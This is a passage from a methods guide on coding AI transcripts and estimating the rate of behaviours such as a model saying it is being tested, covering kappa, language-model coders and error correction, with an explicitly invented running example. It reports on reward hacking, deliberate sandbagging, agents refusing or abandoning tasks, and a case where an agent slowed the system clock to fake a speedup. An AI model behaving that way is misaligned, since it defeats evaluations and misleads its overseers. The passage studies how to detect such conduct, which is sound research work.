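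### Why rare behaviours need the whole table

The four counts allow a more direct question. When one coder says "yes", how often does the other say so too? This is the agreement on positives:

agreement on positives = 2 × both yes / (first coder's yes + second coder's yes)

Agreement is 272 / 280, or 97%, for the first category and 4 / 12, or 33%, for the second. Both coders reported that the model calls the scenario unreal in 3% of the hits, but only 4 of the 12 transcripts that either coder put in that category were chosen by both.

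The table also shows how much disagreement between coders could change the rate. The model says it is being tested in 68% of the hits if both coders must say "yes" for a transcript to count, and in 72% if one "yes" is enough. For the second category, the same two rules give 1% and 5%. Both categories have the same number of disagreements, but these change the first rate by about a twentieth and the second by a factor of five.

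Kappa doesn't show which of the two rare figures is closer to the truth. If the third reader rejected all eight disputed transcripts in the second category, each coder would have raised four false alarms and the rate would be 1%. If he upheld all eight, each coder would have missed four of the ten known cases, and both would probably have missed some other cases too. If they found cases independently, the usual estimate of the total would be 6 × 6 / 2 = 18 cases, or 9%. The cross-table and kappa would be the same in both situations. In the example, he upholds three of the eight, which makes five cases, or 2.5%.

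The problem is worse among non-hits. Suppose two coders had read the earlier sample of 2,000 non-hits, and each had marked six as cases, with two in common. They would have agreed on 99.6% of the transcripts, but the estimated number of missed cases would be 99 if both coders had to mark a transcript for it to count as a case, and 494 if only one did.

Confidence intervals show some of this uncertainty. The large-sample formulas in Gwet's paper give a 95% interval for kappa of 0.84 to 0.97 in the first category and −0.04 to 0.66 in the second. The second interval is wide because it depends on ten transcripts. The interval for AC1 in the second category is narrow, at 0.93 to 0.99, but it includes the 0.94 that unrelated coders would get.

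Having both coders read more randomly chosen transcripts would help, but slowly, since each coder would find only about three more positives in every additional 100 hits. Our researcher would do better to search for likely examples, such as transcripts containing "fictional" or "made up", and have both coders read a random sample of those, mixed with other transcripts. She would then have to report the agreement for this group separately.

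### What to report

Readers should be able to recalculate any statistic they prefer, so the researcher publishes the counts as well as the coefficients:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Coders | Two; neither helped to write the codebook or the report |
| Training | 40 pilot transcripts in two rounds, with feedback after each |
| Codebook | Version 1.1 |
| Coded twice | 200 of 1,000 unread hits and 200 of 96,800 unread non-hits, drawn at random |
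| Hidden from the coders | Search result, model, task result, expected finding |
| Says it is being tested, hits | Both yes 136, first only 4, second only 4, both no 56; kappa 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97) |
| Says the scenario is not real, hits | Both yes 2, first only 4, second only 4, both no 190; kappa 0.31 (−0.04 to 0.66) |
| Both categories, non-hits | Both no 200; kappa undefined |
| Disputes | A third reader upheld 4 of 8 in the first category and 3 of 8 in the second |

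A report needs to give kappa separately for each category. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends calculating and checking it this way because a single overall value can hide the paradox. If our researcher pooled her two categories, the 0.90 would make the 0.31 harder to see.

With more than two coders, it is also useful to report the results for each pair. The Polish study does this and prints the full cross-tables in an appendix. Its pooled kappa is 0.74, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.85, but the kappas for the three pairs were 0.47, 0.83 and 0.90. Each pair read a different set of 40 articles, so the low value could mean that the first two coders understood the codebook differently or that they had harder articles. Both agreed well with the third coder, which makes harder articles a plausible explanation. The study notes that kappa falls when one label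 is more common, and that 61% of its articles were positive. This imbalance had very little effect here, since an even split with the same percent agreement would have raised the pooled kappa only from 0.74 to 0.75.

Readers also need to know whether the coders helped write the codebook. Halpin distinguishes agreement within the team that wrote it from agreement among people who had no part in it, and argues that reporting only the first kind can create an illusion of rigour. People who have discussed a category for months share an understanding of it that they may not have written down. Agreement between two outsiders after 40 practice transcripts is better evidence that the written rules are enough.

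### Thresholds

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed the labels that most researchers still attach to kappa:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Krippendorff is stricter. McDonald and colleagues quote him as saying that researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions. Halpin cites other authors who want at least 0.8 to 0.9, or 0.8 on 95% of the codes.

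None of these numbers comes from a theory of how much error would undermine a conclusion. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary", and the University of York's notes on *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* say that how good agreement must be depends on the purpose of the assessment. A kappa of 0.90 is high enough to support the claim that most of the hits are genuine, because about 70% are genuine whichever coder is right. It may be too low to support a claim that the rate among hits rose from 70% to 72% with a new model, because counting hits that either coder marked as genuine, rather than only those that both did, changes the rate by more than two percentage points.

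A fixed cut-off also treats common and rare categories differently. The coders in the example disagreed the same number of times in both categories, but on Landis and Koch's scale their agreement would be "almost perfect" for one and "fair" for the other. A researcher who wanted a better rating could change the mix of transcripts. Pooling the 200 hits with the 200 non-hits would raise kappa for the first category from 0.90 to 0.96, even if the coders changed none of their labels.

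She could also change the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, one pair of raters got a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 from the same labels. The study interprets both using Landis and Koch's scale, on which the kappa is "moderate" and the AC1 is "substantial". Vach and Gerke and the review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* object to applying this scale to AC1 because it was meant for kappa.

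McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers could register a target for agreement in advance and justify it. This at least prevents them from choosing the target after seeing the result. For a rare behaviour, the target should include agreement on positives and a minimum number of positive units, since two or three transcripts could determine whether a target for kappa alone is met.

### Coders who make the same mistake

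McDonald and colleagues describe reliability as getting the same answer and validity as getting the correct one. All the statistics above measure reliability.

Suppose the researcher had told both coders in training that any mention of a "test environment" counts as a case, although the codebook excludes tests of software. If 15 of the 200 hits mentioned a test server and nothing else relevant, both coders would wrongly say "yes" to all 15. If they made no other mistakes, they would agree on every transcript, with a kappa of 1, and report 155 cases instead of 140. Across all 1,200 hits, the estimate would be 930 cases instead of 840. The third reader would never see the 15 transcripts, because the coders agreed on them.

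Coders can also miss cases by making the same mistake. If the software that displays the transcripts leaves out the model's reasoning, both coders will say "no" to every transcript in which the suspicion appears only there. AC1 doesn't correct for this, because Gwet's model assumes that coders are correct whenever they aren't guessing.

Coders with similar backgrounds are more likely to share mistakes. Webb and colleagues warn that their two coders came from the same institution and may have shared unspoken assumptions about students' writing, so coders elsewhere might disagree more. Such coders can also know things that aren't in the codebook. In an example Webb and colleagues give, a student wrote about treating "Leah", who had eaten bad shrimp. The team knew at once that Leah was an orange that had played the patient in a class exercise, but an outside coder would have had no way of knowing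 this.

Our researcher can test for shared mistakes by giving the coders some transcripts whose correct labels she knows. She could insert a plain remark about being tested into a few ordinary transcripts, sometimes in the reasoning, and add other transcripts that mention only test servers. If both coders miss the same planted remark, she has found an error that no agreement statistic could reveal. She should leave all of these transcripts out of the count. She could also ask someone who knows the tasks well, but didn't train the coders, to reread a random sample of the transcripts they agreed on.

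### Whether interpretive research needs these statistics

Many researchers who work with texts object to using agreement statistics at all. Some of their reasons are good, and McDonald and colleagues explain them in detail for studies of how people use computers.

In grounded theory, codes are an interim product that helps the analyst build an explanation. If two analysts read the same passage differently, the difference may lead them to a better idea. An ethnographer who has spent four years with a community interprets her notes with knowledge that a second coder can't acquire from a codebook. Other researchers want to bring out perspectives that established categories ignore, and requiring everyone to apply the same categories may defeat that purpose. Halpin also worries that, with enough training, coders may stop judging and produce the labels they think the researcher expects.

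The opposing argument is that an analysis only its author could have produced is hard to distinguish from a prejudice. McDonald and colleagues recommend deciding whether to use agreement statistics based on a study's method and claims, rather than setting one rule for all research. They list circumstances in which the statistics are appropriate, including dividing a large collection between coders, applying categories fixed in advance, and reporting results as numbers. If findings depend on frequency counts, they write, "there is a strong argument that IRR should be used", where IRR is inter-rater reliability, their term for agreement statistics.

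Readers assess interpretations and counts differently. Suppose our researcher argues that the model treats suspected tests as a kind of game. She can quote the passages behind this view, and readers can decide whether they find it convincing. Another analyst might read the same passages as anxiety, and both readings could be worth having. But if she reports that in 70% of the hits the model says it is being tested, readers can't inspect 840 separate judgements. They have to assume that another careful person using the same codebook would have reached roughly the same number, and she can test that assumption by double coding.

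McDonald and colleagues say that agreement statistics matter more as coding requires more interpretation. For this kind of work, that rule is a better guide than their suggestion that yes-or-no coding probably needs only one coder. They didn't calculate agreement for their own count of whether papers mentioned certain methods, which was reasonable because recognising such a mention takes little interpretation. But a yes-or-no question can be as hard as any other. When the question was "Does the model say that it is being tested?", the earlier adjudicators had to settle 30 doubtful hits out of 200.

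## Using a language model as the coder

Our researcher's two coders each read 400 transcripts. A language model can read all 100,000, so she doesn't need a search to select which ones it reads. She gives a model version 1.1 of the codebook and has it code each transcript for whether the model under study says it is being tested. It codes 1,500 transcripts as "yes".

Suppose the collection really contains 1,250 cases, a little more than her earlier estimate of 1,136. The model coder finds 1,125 of them and wrongly labels 375 other transcripts as cases. Its recall is 90%, its precision 75% and its specificity 99.6%. She can't see these figures, so she has to estimate them. Readers need to know how she produced the labels to judge her estimates.

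### What to disclose

A record of the invented coding run could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model coder | Full version name with its release date, as returned by the developer's server |
| Dates of coding | 2 to 5 September 2026 |
| Relation to the model studied | Different developer |
| Prompt | Instructions and codebook version 1.1, attached exactly as sent |
| Settings | Temperature 0; default reasoning; at most 2,000 tokens per answer |
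| Text shown | Replies, recorded reasoning and tool results, but only the first 5,000 characters of each tool result |
| Long transcripts | Overlapping parts; one "yes" makes the whole transcript a "yes" |
| Output format | A quoted passage, a short reason, then "yes" or "no" |
| Retries | Up to two after an unreadable answer |
| Failures | 60 transcripts (40 unreadable answers, 20 refusals to answer); two people coded these and found no cases |
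| Repeat runs | 2,000 random transcripts, three times each; 1,990 got the same label every time |

A product name doesn't identify the coder, because developers change the model behind the name. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sorted 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot by purpose, such as schooling or leisure. They give the coder's exact version, GPT-4o-mini-2024-07-18, and print every prompt. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole set-up whenever the model changes, since two models may respond differently to the same prompt.

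The prompt should be reported word for word because it contains decision rules that a summary would leave out. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied how 17 chatbots reply when a simulated user mentions thoughts of suicide and then refuses outside help. Mistral Small checked each reply for a referral to outside help during the conversation, and Grok 4.3 coded all the replies afterwards. The published prompts show that Mistral Small had to answer "true" when unsure, while Grok 4.3 was instructed not to lean that way.

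The coder can be given more than a single transcript. Daepp and Slaughter's coder first summarised all the conversations they had sampled from a user, up to 20, and then labelled each conversation with that summary in view. This made the labels much more accurate in development. But if the summary wrongly describes a teacher as a student, the coder may mislabel all of that user's conversations about lessons, so errors tend to be clustered by user.

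Papers should report failures separately because they are rarely random. Nepal and colleagues left out 407 replies that contained no text, and 358 came from one chatbot, GLM 5.3. When they asked other models to recode 200 replies as a check, Claude Opus 5 returned unreadable output for 69 and Gemini 3.7 Flash for 36. If a coder fails more often on disturbing material, leaving out its failures will lower the measured rate of the behaviour a safety researcher wants to count.

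The output format can help people catch errors. Dubois and colleagues warn that model coders sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and recommend making them cite the relevant lines. They also suggest asking for the explanation before the label. But a fluent explanation doesn't guarantee correct coding, as an example from METR will show.

### When models agree with each other

Two models can make the same mistakes, just as two human coders can. Suppose 300 of the model coder's 375 false labels come from remarks about test servers. The same model will probably repeat most of these mistakes in a second run, and another model may make them too, since it is given the same codebook and was trained on much the same text. Agreement between runs or between models therefore doesn't show that the labels are correct.

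Repeat runs are still useful for measuring stability. In the invented record, 99.5% of the transcripts got the same label in all three runs, but nearly all of those were clear negatives. Only 34 transcripts received a "yes" in any run, and 10 of those changed between runs, so the positive labels were much less stable than the overall figure suggests.

The temperature also matters. Nepal and colleagues coded 5,200 replies three times at a temperature of 0.3, because repeated runs at 0 would have been almost identical and therefore uninformative. Their main coding used 0, so the check measures how easily the labels change at a slightly higher temperature.

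Mistral Small and Grok 4.3 agreed on whether a reply contained a referral in 98.6% of 41,038 replies, with a kappa of 0.97. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on which of the two models did the coding, or on their opposite instructions for doubtful cases. But a passing mention of a crisis line counts as a referral under both prompts, so the agreement isn't evidence that this definition is right, and a clinician might reject it.

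A coder may also favour its own outputs or those of similar models, a preference that several studies cited by Dubois and colleagues found in models that grade text. Nepal and colleagues disclose that Grok 4.3 comes from the same company as Grok 4.7, one of the chatbots they tested. They looked for favouritism by comparing how often each model matched the consensus of the others on its own company's replies and on everyone else's. The differences were small. Claude Opus 5 matched the consensus on 98.5% of its own company's replies and 98.9% of the rest, and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 96.0% and 97.9%. They could not run the test for Grok 4.3 because the sample came from the first 11 chatbots they tested, which did not include Grok 4.7.

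### A refusal coder with a score of 0.998

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their guide by building a language model coder for refusals. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and in a few transcripts they seemed to be refusing the tasks. A search of the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways.

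They therefore wrote a prompt with four categories. "No refusal" means that the agent earnestly tries to solve the task. "Partial refusal" means that it refuses at some point but makes meaningful progress. "Indirect refusal" means that it avoids the task without saying so. "Critical refusal" means that it refuses persistently and never attempts the task. The coder reads whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the coder sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of classifying it, so they clarified the instructions.

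One researcher then labelled a validation sample by hand, on the grounds that refusals are fairly objective. The model's labels matched with an F1 score of 0.998 for refusal or no refusal, and an accuracy of 99.0% across the four categories. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + missed cases)

The guide's sample sizes are hard to reconcile, and it doesn't give enough information to determine which runs this score covers. The guide describes an evaluation of 40 tasks with ten runs each, or 400 runs, while its database contains 1,247 transcripts from four models and 15 tasks. The validation sample is described as 25% of the dataset and also as 400 samples, but a quarter of 1,247 is about 312, and a quarter of 400 is 100. If four models each made 400 runs, a quarter of the 1,600 would be 400, but the database should then cover 40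 tasks. The 400 could also be all the runs of a single model.

It is also unclear which model scored 0.998. Dubois and colleagues write that they validated "the scanner model (GPT-5)", but in the next sentence they attribute the score to Sonnet 4. Perhaps they tested both models and reported only one result. By their own advice, a score for Sonnet 4 would not validate GPT-5.

If the score is the F1 for refusals in 400 transcripts, the coder made exactly one error and correctly found between 200 and 332 refusals. With fewer than 200, a single error would have lowered the score to 0.997 or lower. Refusals would therefore make up at least half of the validation sample, a much higher share than a researcher would find when counting a rare behaviour.

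After the validation, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents had abandoned the task, claiming it was unsolvable or the software was broken. They expanded the definition of "indirect refusal" to include abandoning a task as unsolvable, ran the coder again and found that it distinguished better between kinds of non-compliance. They don't report a score for the second run in the text.

Both the 0.998 and the human labels behind it are based on the old definition. If the researcher had labelled 20 abandoned tasks as "no refusal", a coder that applied the new definition perfectly would disagree with all 20 labels and appear to be right only 95% of the time. To validate the new version, someone has to relabel the sample or, better, label a fresh one, since these transcripts prompted the change. The prompt printed in the guide's appendix contains the new definition, so anyone who copies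 it gets a coder without a published score.

The change could also raise the refusal rate considerably. In the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts, some models declared tasks unsolvable or otherwise gave up in a large share of their messages. Dubois and colleagues end the example with a chart of refusal counts for each model. The example is meant to teach a workflow, so these gaps matter less than they would in a study of how often models refuse, where each version of the definition would need its own labels and score.

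### Validation samples with extra cases

It makes sense to put extra cases in a validation sample, because a random 400 of the invented transcripts would contain about five. But precision and F1 then describe the sample and can't be carried over to the collection. The same model coder, with the same recall and specificity, would score like this:

| | 200 cases and 200 non-cases | Whole collection |
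|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 180 | 1,125 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 125 |
| False positives | 0.8 on average | 375 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 99.6% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

A developer who reported only the 0.95 would give no hint that a quarter of the positive labels are wrong.

In practice the researcher doesn't know which transcripts are cases, so she has to use the coder's labels to find them. She might sample 200 of the 1,500 positives and 200 of the 98,500 negatives. The sampled positives will give her a fair estimate of precision. But there is a more than 75% chance that the sampled negatives will include no missed cases, and finding none would still be compatible with almost 1,500 missed cases among all the negatives.

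Nepal and colleagues drew their validation sample in a similar way. Several of the behaviours they cared about were uncommon, so they used Grok 4.3's labels to select 32 replies from each of three groups: replies that acknowledged the chatbot's limits, accepted the user's wish to talk only to it, or advised the user to move away from anything dangerous. They added 15 replies chosen at random from the rest, for a total of 111. A member of the team used the first 11 for training and coded the other 100 without seeing Grok's labels or the chatbot's name.

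The study kept only the categories on which the coder and the model reached a kappa above 0.60. Across the ten categories it analysed, they agreed on 901 of 991 judgements (90.9%), and kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. The study dropped "accepts the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot", which had a kappa of 0.28 even though the sample had been enriched for it. Publishing the failures as well as the successes helps readers, who might otherwise assume the model could code every category in the prompt.

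Nepal and colleagues say these figures describe a sample enriched with difficult cases and don't show how common the behaviours are. The sample also tests some categories more thoroughly than others. One of their main results is that only 173 of 8,818 replies urging outside help (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. They didn't enrich the sample for replies that asked this, so the kappa for that category may depend on very few replies.

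The 100 replies also came only from the 11 chatbots tested first. The study compares older and newer versions of five chatbots, and all five newer versions were among the six chatbots tested later. If Grok 4.3 interprets their wording less accurately, the comparison of what old and new versions say could be wrong. The study's main result, that newer versions stop recommending help sooner, is more reliable because it uses Mistral Small's labels for referrals, which Grok 4.3 matched closely.

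### How well people agree

A model coder can hardly be expected to match human labels more closely than people match each other. Nepal and colleagues had only one human coder, so they couldn't measure this. Daepp and Slaughter had two, who labelled 590 conversations to develop the prompt and another 756 to validate it. The validation results were:

| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 69.8% | 0.609 |
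| First person and model | 73.8% | 0.659 |
| Second person and model | 64.8% | 0.546 |

The two people had reached a kappa of 0.852 on the development conversations. The drop to 0.609 shows that a score can be misleadingly high when it comes from the material people used to work out the rules.

Daepp and Slaughter conclude that the model is at least as reliable as a second human coder, noting that it agreed with the first coder more often than the second coder did. However, it agreed with the second coder less often. On average it matched a human coder 69.3% of the time, about as often as the two humans matched each other. It is fair to call the model about as reliable as a second human coder, but the two humans disagreed on about three in ten conversations in this task.

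They also report a kappa of 0.743 between the model and the human consensus, but only for conversations on which both people agreed, which leaves out the hardest 30%. They take this kappa as a sign that the disagreements reflect real ambiguity rather than systematic error. But the model chose a different label in 19.5% of the cases where both people chose the same one, and ambiguity is a poor explanation for those.

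Two details make the validation harder to interpret. The main text gives a kappa of 0.605 for the two people and the model together, while the appendix gives 0.605 for the two people alone and 0.603 for all three. The difference is trivial here, but the main text gives only percentage agreement for the two people, not a kappa. Also, GPT-4o-mini, which was the model coder, translated the non-English conversations into English for the people. If it mistranslated a Hindi phrase, the people could have made the same coding mistake as the model.

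### METR's labelled transcripts

A shared collection of transcripts with known labels could save work for researchers who build model coders. METR published one in 2025, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 attempts by 21 models at 403 software and research tasks, with labels for behaviour that threatens the integrity of an evaluation. The main kinds are reward hacking, such as cheating a task's scoring, and sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly.

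METR looked for natural examples of reward hacking and sandbagging in existing runs by checking suspicious scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using models to classify transcripts. People reviewed every example of reward hacking before METR included it. There were only 103 of these, and METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them or give up on them, and had another model remove any mention of these instructions from the reasoning. This produced 1,505 more transcripts.

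| Group | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that people confirmed, without instructions to misbehave | 171 |
| Behaviour that METR induced | 1,505 |
| Harmless, after review by people | 1,014 |
| Presumed harmless, not reviewed | 8,229 |

People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, or 24.6%. This may be where the 25% in Dubois and colleagues' refusal example comes from, since they cite MALT for that choice. But METR reviewed every transcript with a confirmed behaviour and only some of the rest, so the reviewed transcripts were not a random quarter.

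METR estimates that 6% of the unreviewed labels are wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the 171 natural examples. METR warns that its label frequencies do not meaningfully measure how common the behaviours are, because of how it chose the runs.

METR tested model coders on only the reviewed transcripts, asking each coder for a score from 0 to 10. The best coder scored a randomly chosen reward-hacking run higher than a randomly chosen harmless run about 96% of the time. For sandbagging, the figure was 91%. METR's staff could handle a false positive rate of around 5%, and at that rate the best coders caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

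That is good enough for choosing transcripts for people to read, but not for counting. At the same error rates as for reward hacking, a coder would find about 1,090 of the 1,250 cases in the invented collection and wrongly count more than 4,900 others. The published share would be 6.0% instead of the true 1.25%.

The coders missed some blatant cases. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program replaced the system's clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly. The coder, o4-mini, scored the run 0, explaining that the agent had made valid improvements without "mocking timers". Hiding the agent's reasoning from the coders had little effect on how well they detected reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code, but made them noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging.

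These results may also overstate how well the coders perform. METR excluded runs with other kinds of misbehaviour from each test and notes that its induced examples are often obvious. It also found some of the natural examples with the help of models, so cases that models tend to overlook are probably under-represented. But METR spent little effort on improving its prompts and used models from 2025 as coders. A current model might do much better, and a researcher can check this by running it on the same transcripts.

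### How the choice of model and prompt can change a finding

Different models and prompts will produce different rates. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues report in a preliminary draft, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), that small changes of this kind moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points on typical business strategy research tasks. They recommend measuring variation between models, between prompts and between repeat runs separately, because a coder can be consistent in one respect but not another.

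They also explain, following Ludwig and colleagues, why a highly accurate coder can still produce a misleading comparison. Suppose two models each show a behaviour in 10% of their transcripts, and the coder labels 95% of the transcripts correctly for both. If all its errors on the first model are false positives and all its errors on the second are misses, the measured rates will be 15% for the first and 5% for the second.

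In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often coding errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads a researcher to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. They used 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets that already had human labels. Eighteen models labeled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

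They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain a larger share of right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They treated any statistically significant difference in the human labels as a true effect.

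| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o, average over prompts | Possible with at least one of all models and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A difference where the human labels show none | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| No difference where the human labels show one | 31.7% | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 68.3% |

In 68.3% of cases with a true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt reversed the effect. This measures what a dishonest researcher could do with at least 90 combinations to choose from, some of them using very small models. A combination picked at random reversed a true effect in about 8% of cases, and in about 4% with the best models. Even when limited to the seven best models, a researcher could produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a true one in 68.1%.

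The risk for an honest researcher is the average of the rate of wrong conclusions where there is no effect and the rate where there is one. It was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, which is hardly better than the 53% from random labels. Models that matched the human labels well generally did better, but on one task, a combination with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half of the time.

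The study's standard for a wrong conclusion is strict. A p-value that moves from 0.04 with human labels to 0.06 with a model's counts as one, although the two results are nearly the same. Error rates peaked near the 0.05 threshold but stayed substantial far from it. In another respect the test was easy, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed. The models they used, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind current ones, so the 31% may be too high for a coder chosen today, but it isn't safe to assume the problem has gone away without testing.

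Whether a prompt was short or detailed, and whether it included examples, explained almost none of the differences in risk, so writing better prompts is not an obvious solution. This is compatible with the reversals above, because rewording a prompt could still change the answer to a particular question even though no style of prompt was reliably better.

### Three remedies

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model, prompts and settings before coding. This stops a researcher from trying 20 prompts and publishing the most striking rate. It doesn't ensure that the registered prompt is good, and an honest researcher who picks one of the best models in advance still faces the 31% risk. Registration also has to leave room for corrections. Dubois and colleagues were right to change their definition when they found that it overlooked abandoned tasks. A researcher who had registered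 the old definition could report both rates and explain the change.

Another safeguard is to code the same transcripts with several models and prompts and publish every result. If five combinations labelled between 900 and 2,300 of the invented transcripts as cases, readers would know not to trust the second digit of 1.5%. The range depends on which models and prompts the researcher includes, since one weak model can widen it and five similar models can make it deceptively narrow. It may not contain the true rate if all the coders misread remarks about test servers. Disagreements between the coders also show her which transcripts people should read first.

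Of these remedies, only human labels directly measure the coder's errors. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, conclusions based on just 100 human labels produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for conclusions that mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. But small samples miss many real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of error was still about 20%. Statistical corrections reduced false differences to the expected level but increased the share of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

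Those tasks mostly involved fairly common categories. Without a model, people would have to read thousands of transcripts to code a behaviour as rare as the one in the invented example. Our researcher can instead treat the model coder's labels as she treated the search results. People who haven't seen the model's answers label a random sample of the positives and another of the negatives, and she uses their labels to correct the 1.5%.

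## Turning coded counts into a rate with its uncertainty

The researcher estimates that there are 840 cases among the hits and 296 among the non-hits, having weighted each sample by the size of its group. Her rate for the collection is

(840 + 296) / 100,000 = 1.14%

This is close to the developer's 1.2% only because two errors happened to nearly cancel. About 360 of the 1,200 hits were false, and the search missed about 296 cases. Under her original definition, which counted only outright statements, the true rate was 0.8%, so the same 1,200 hits overstated it by half.

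### An interval for the hand-coded estimate

Each sample has its own 95% interval. The 140 cases in 200 hits are compatible with 757 to 916 cases among all the hits, and the six cases in 2,000 non-hits with 109 to 644 among all the non-hits. Adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits would make the combined interval too wide, because both samples are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. A common method is to measure how far each limit lies from its estimate, square the distances, add them and take the square root:

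distance to the lower limit = √(83² + 187²) = 205

distance to the upper limit = √(76² + 348²) = 356

The interval runs from 931 to 1,492 cases, or from 0.93% to 1.49%.

As with the estimate of recall, nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the six cases among the non-hits. If she had found four, her estimate would be 1.04%, and with eight it would be 1.24%. Reading all of the remaining 1,000 hits would barely narrow the interval, which would still run from 0.95% to 1.48%.

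The interval covers only sampling error, which arises because she read 2,200 transcripts instead of all 100,000. It leaves out the uncertainty about the 30 ambiguous hits, which could move the estimate to 1.04% or 1.22% depending on how she counts them. It also assumes that the readers recognised every case they read. If they missed one in five, the estimate should be 1.42%, and the calculation would not reveal the error. The interval applies only to these 100,000 transcripts, so a claim about how the model behaves on other tasks would need a wider interval to allow for the design effect.

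### Correcting a model coder's count

Suppose the researcher now has a language model code all 100,000 transcripts. This model is cheaper and less accurate than the model coder in the previous example, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the true number of cases is exactly 1,136.

| | Case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,022 | 989 | 2,011 |
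| Not flagged | 114 | 97,875 | 97,989 |
| Total | 1,136 | 98,864 | 100,000 |

The model coder flags 2.0% of the transcripts, and about half of its flags are wrong, because there are 87 non-cases for every case.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles such errors when a language model labels content that may break the site's rules. The errors mostly raise the measured rate of a rare category, so Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until people have checked the items that contribute most to it.

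The correction starts from the earlier equation for the observed share, which adds up correctly flagged cases and wrongly flagged non-cases. Collecting the terms with the true share gives

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + (recall + specificity − 1) × true share

So this coder would flag 1% of a collection with no cases at all, and 0.89 percentage points more for every percentage point of true cases. Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

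true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the numbers from the table, this is (0.02011 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01011 / 0.89, or 1.14%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the share of cases the coder flags (90%) minus the share of non-cases it flags (1%). A perfect coder has a J of 1. If J is 0, the flags are unrelated to the behaviour, and no formula can recover the rate from them.

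The formula needs error rates among true cases and true non-cases, which are easy to confuse with error rates among flagged and unflagged items. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to flag posts containing disclosures. People judged 45 of 376 high-confidence flags to be wrong and found six missed disclosures in 361 unflagged posts. The paper reports a "false positive rate" of 12.0% and a "false negative rate" of 1.7%. But the 12.0% is the share of flags that were wrong, whereas the formula needs the share of posts without disclosures that the model flagged. The 1.7% is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. The paper takes it as a sign that missed disclosures are rare, but that would be true only if there were few unflagged posts. With 20 unflagged posts for every flagged one, the model would miss about one disclosure for every three posts it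 flagged.

The difference is also large in the invented example. There, 30% of the phrase search's hits are false and 0.3% of its non-hits are cases, but its false positive rate is 0.36% and it misses 26% of the cases. Entering 30% and 0.3% into the formula as the two error rates would give an estimated true share of minus 41%.

### How precisely the error rates must be known

The correction recovered exactly 1.14% because the example assumes known error rates. In practice, the researcher must estimate them from a validation sample. Suppose people label 300 transcripts as not showing the behaviour, and the model coder wrongly flagged three of them. Its measured specificity is 99%, but the exact 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

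If the false positive rate is 0.2%, the corrected rate is 2.0%. If the false positive rate is 2.0%, false positives account for all the flags and the corrected rate is zero. A higher false positive rate gives a negative number, which researchers usually report as zero. From the uncertainty about specificity alone, the corrected rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 2%. One more error among the 300 would lower the estimate from 1.14% to 0.76%, and one fewer would raise it to 1.5%.

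Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines all the sources of sampling error:

variance = [ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ + T² × R(1 − R)/m₁ ] / J²

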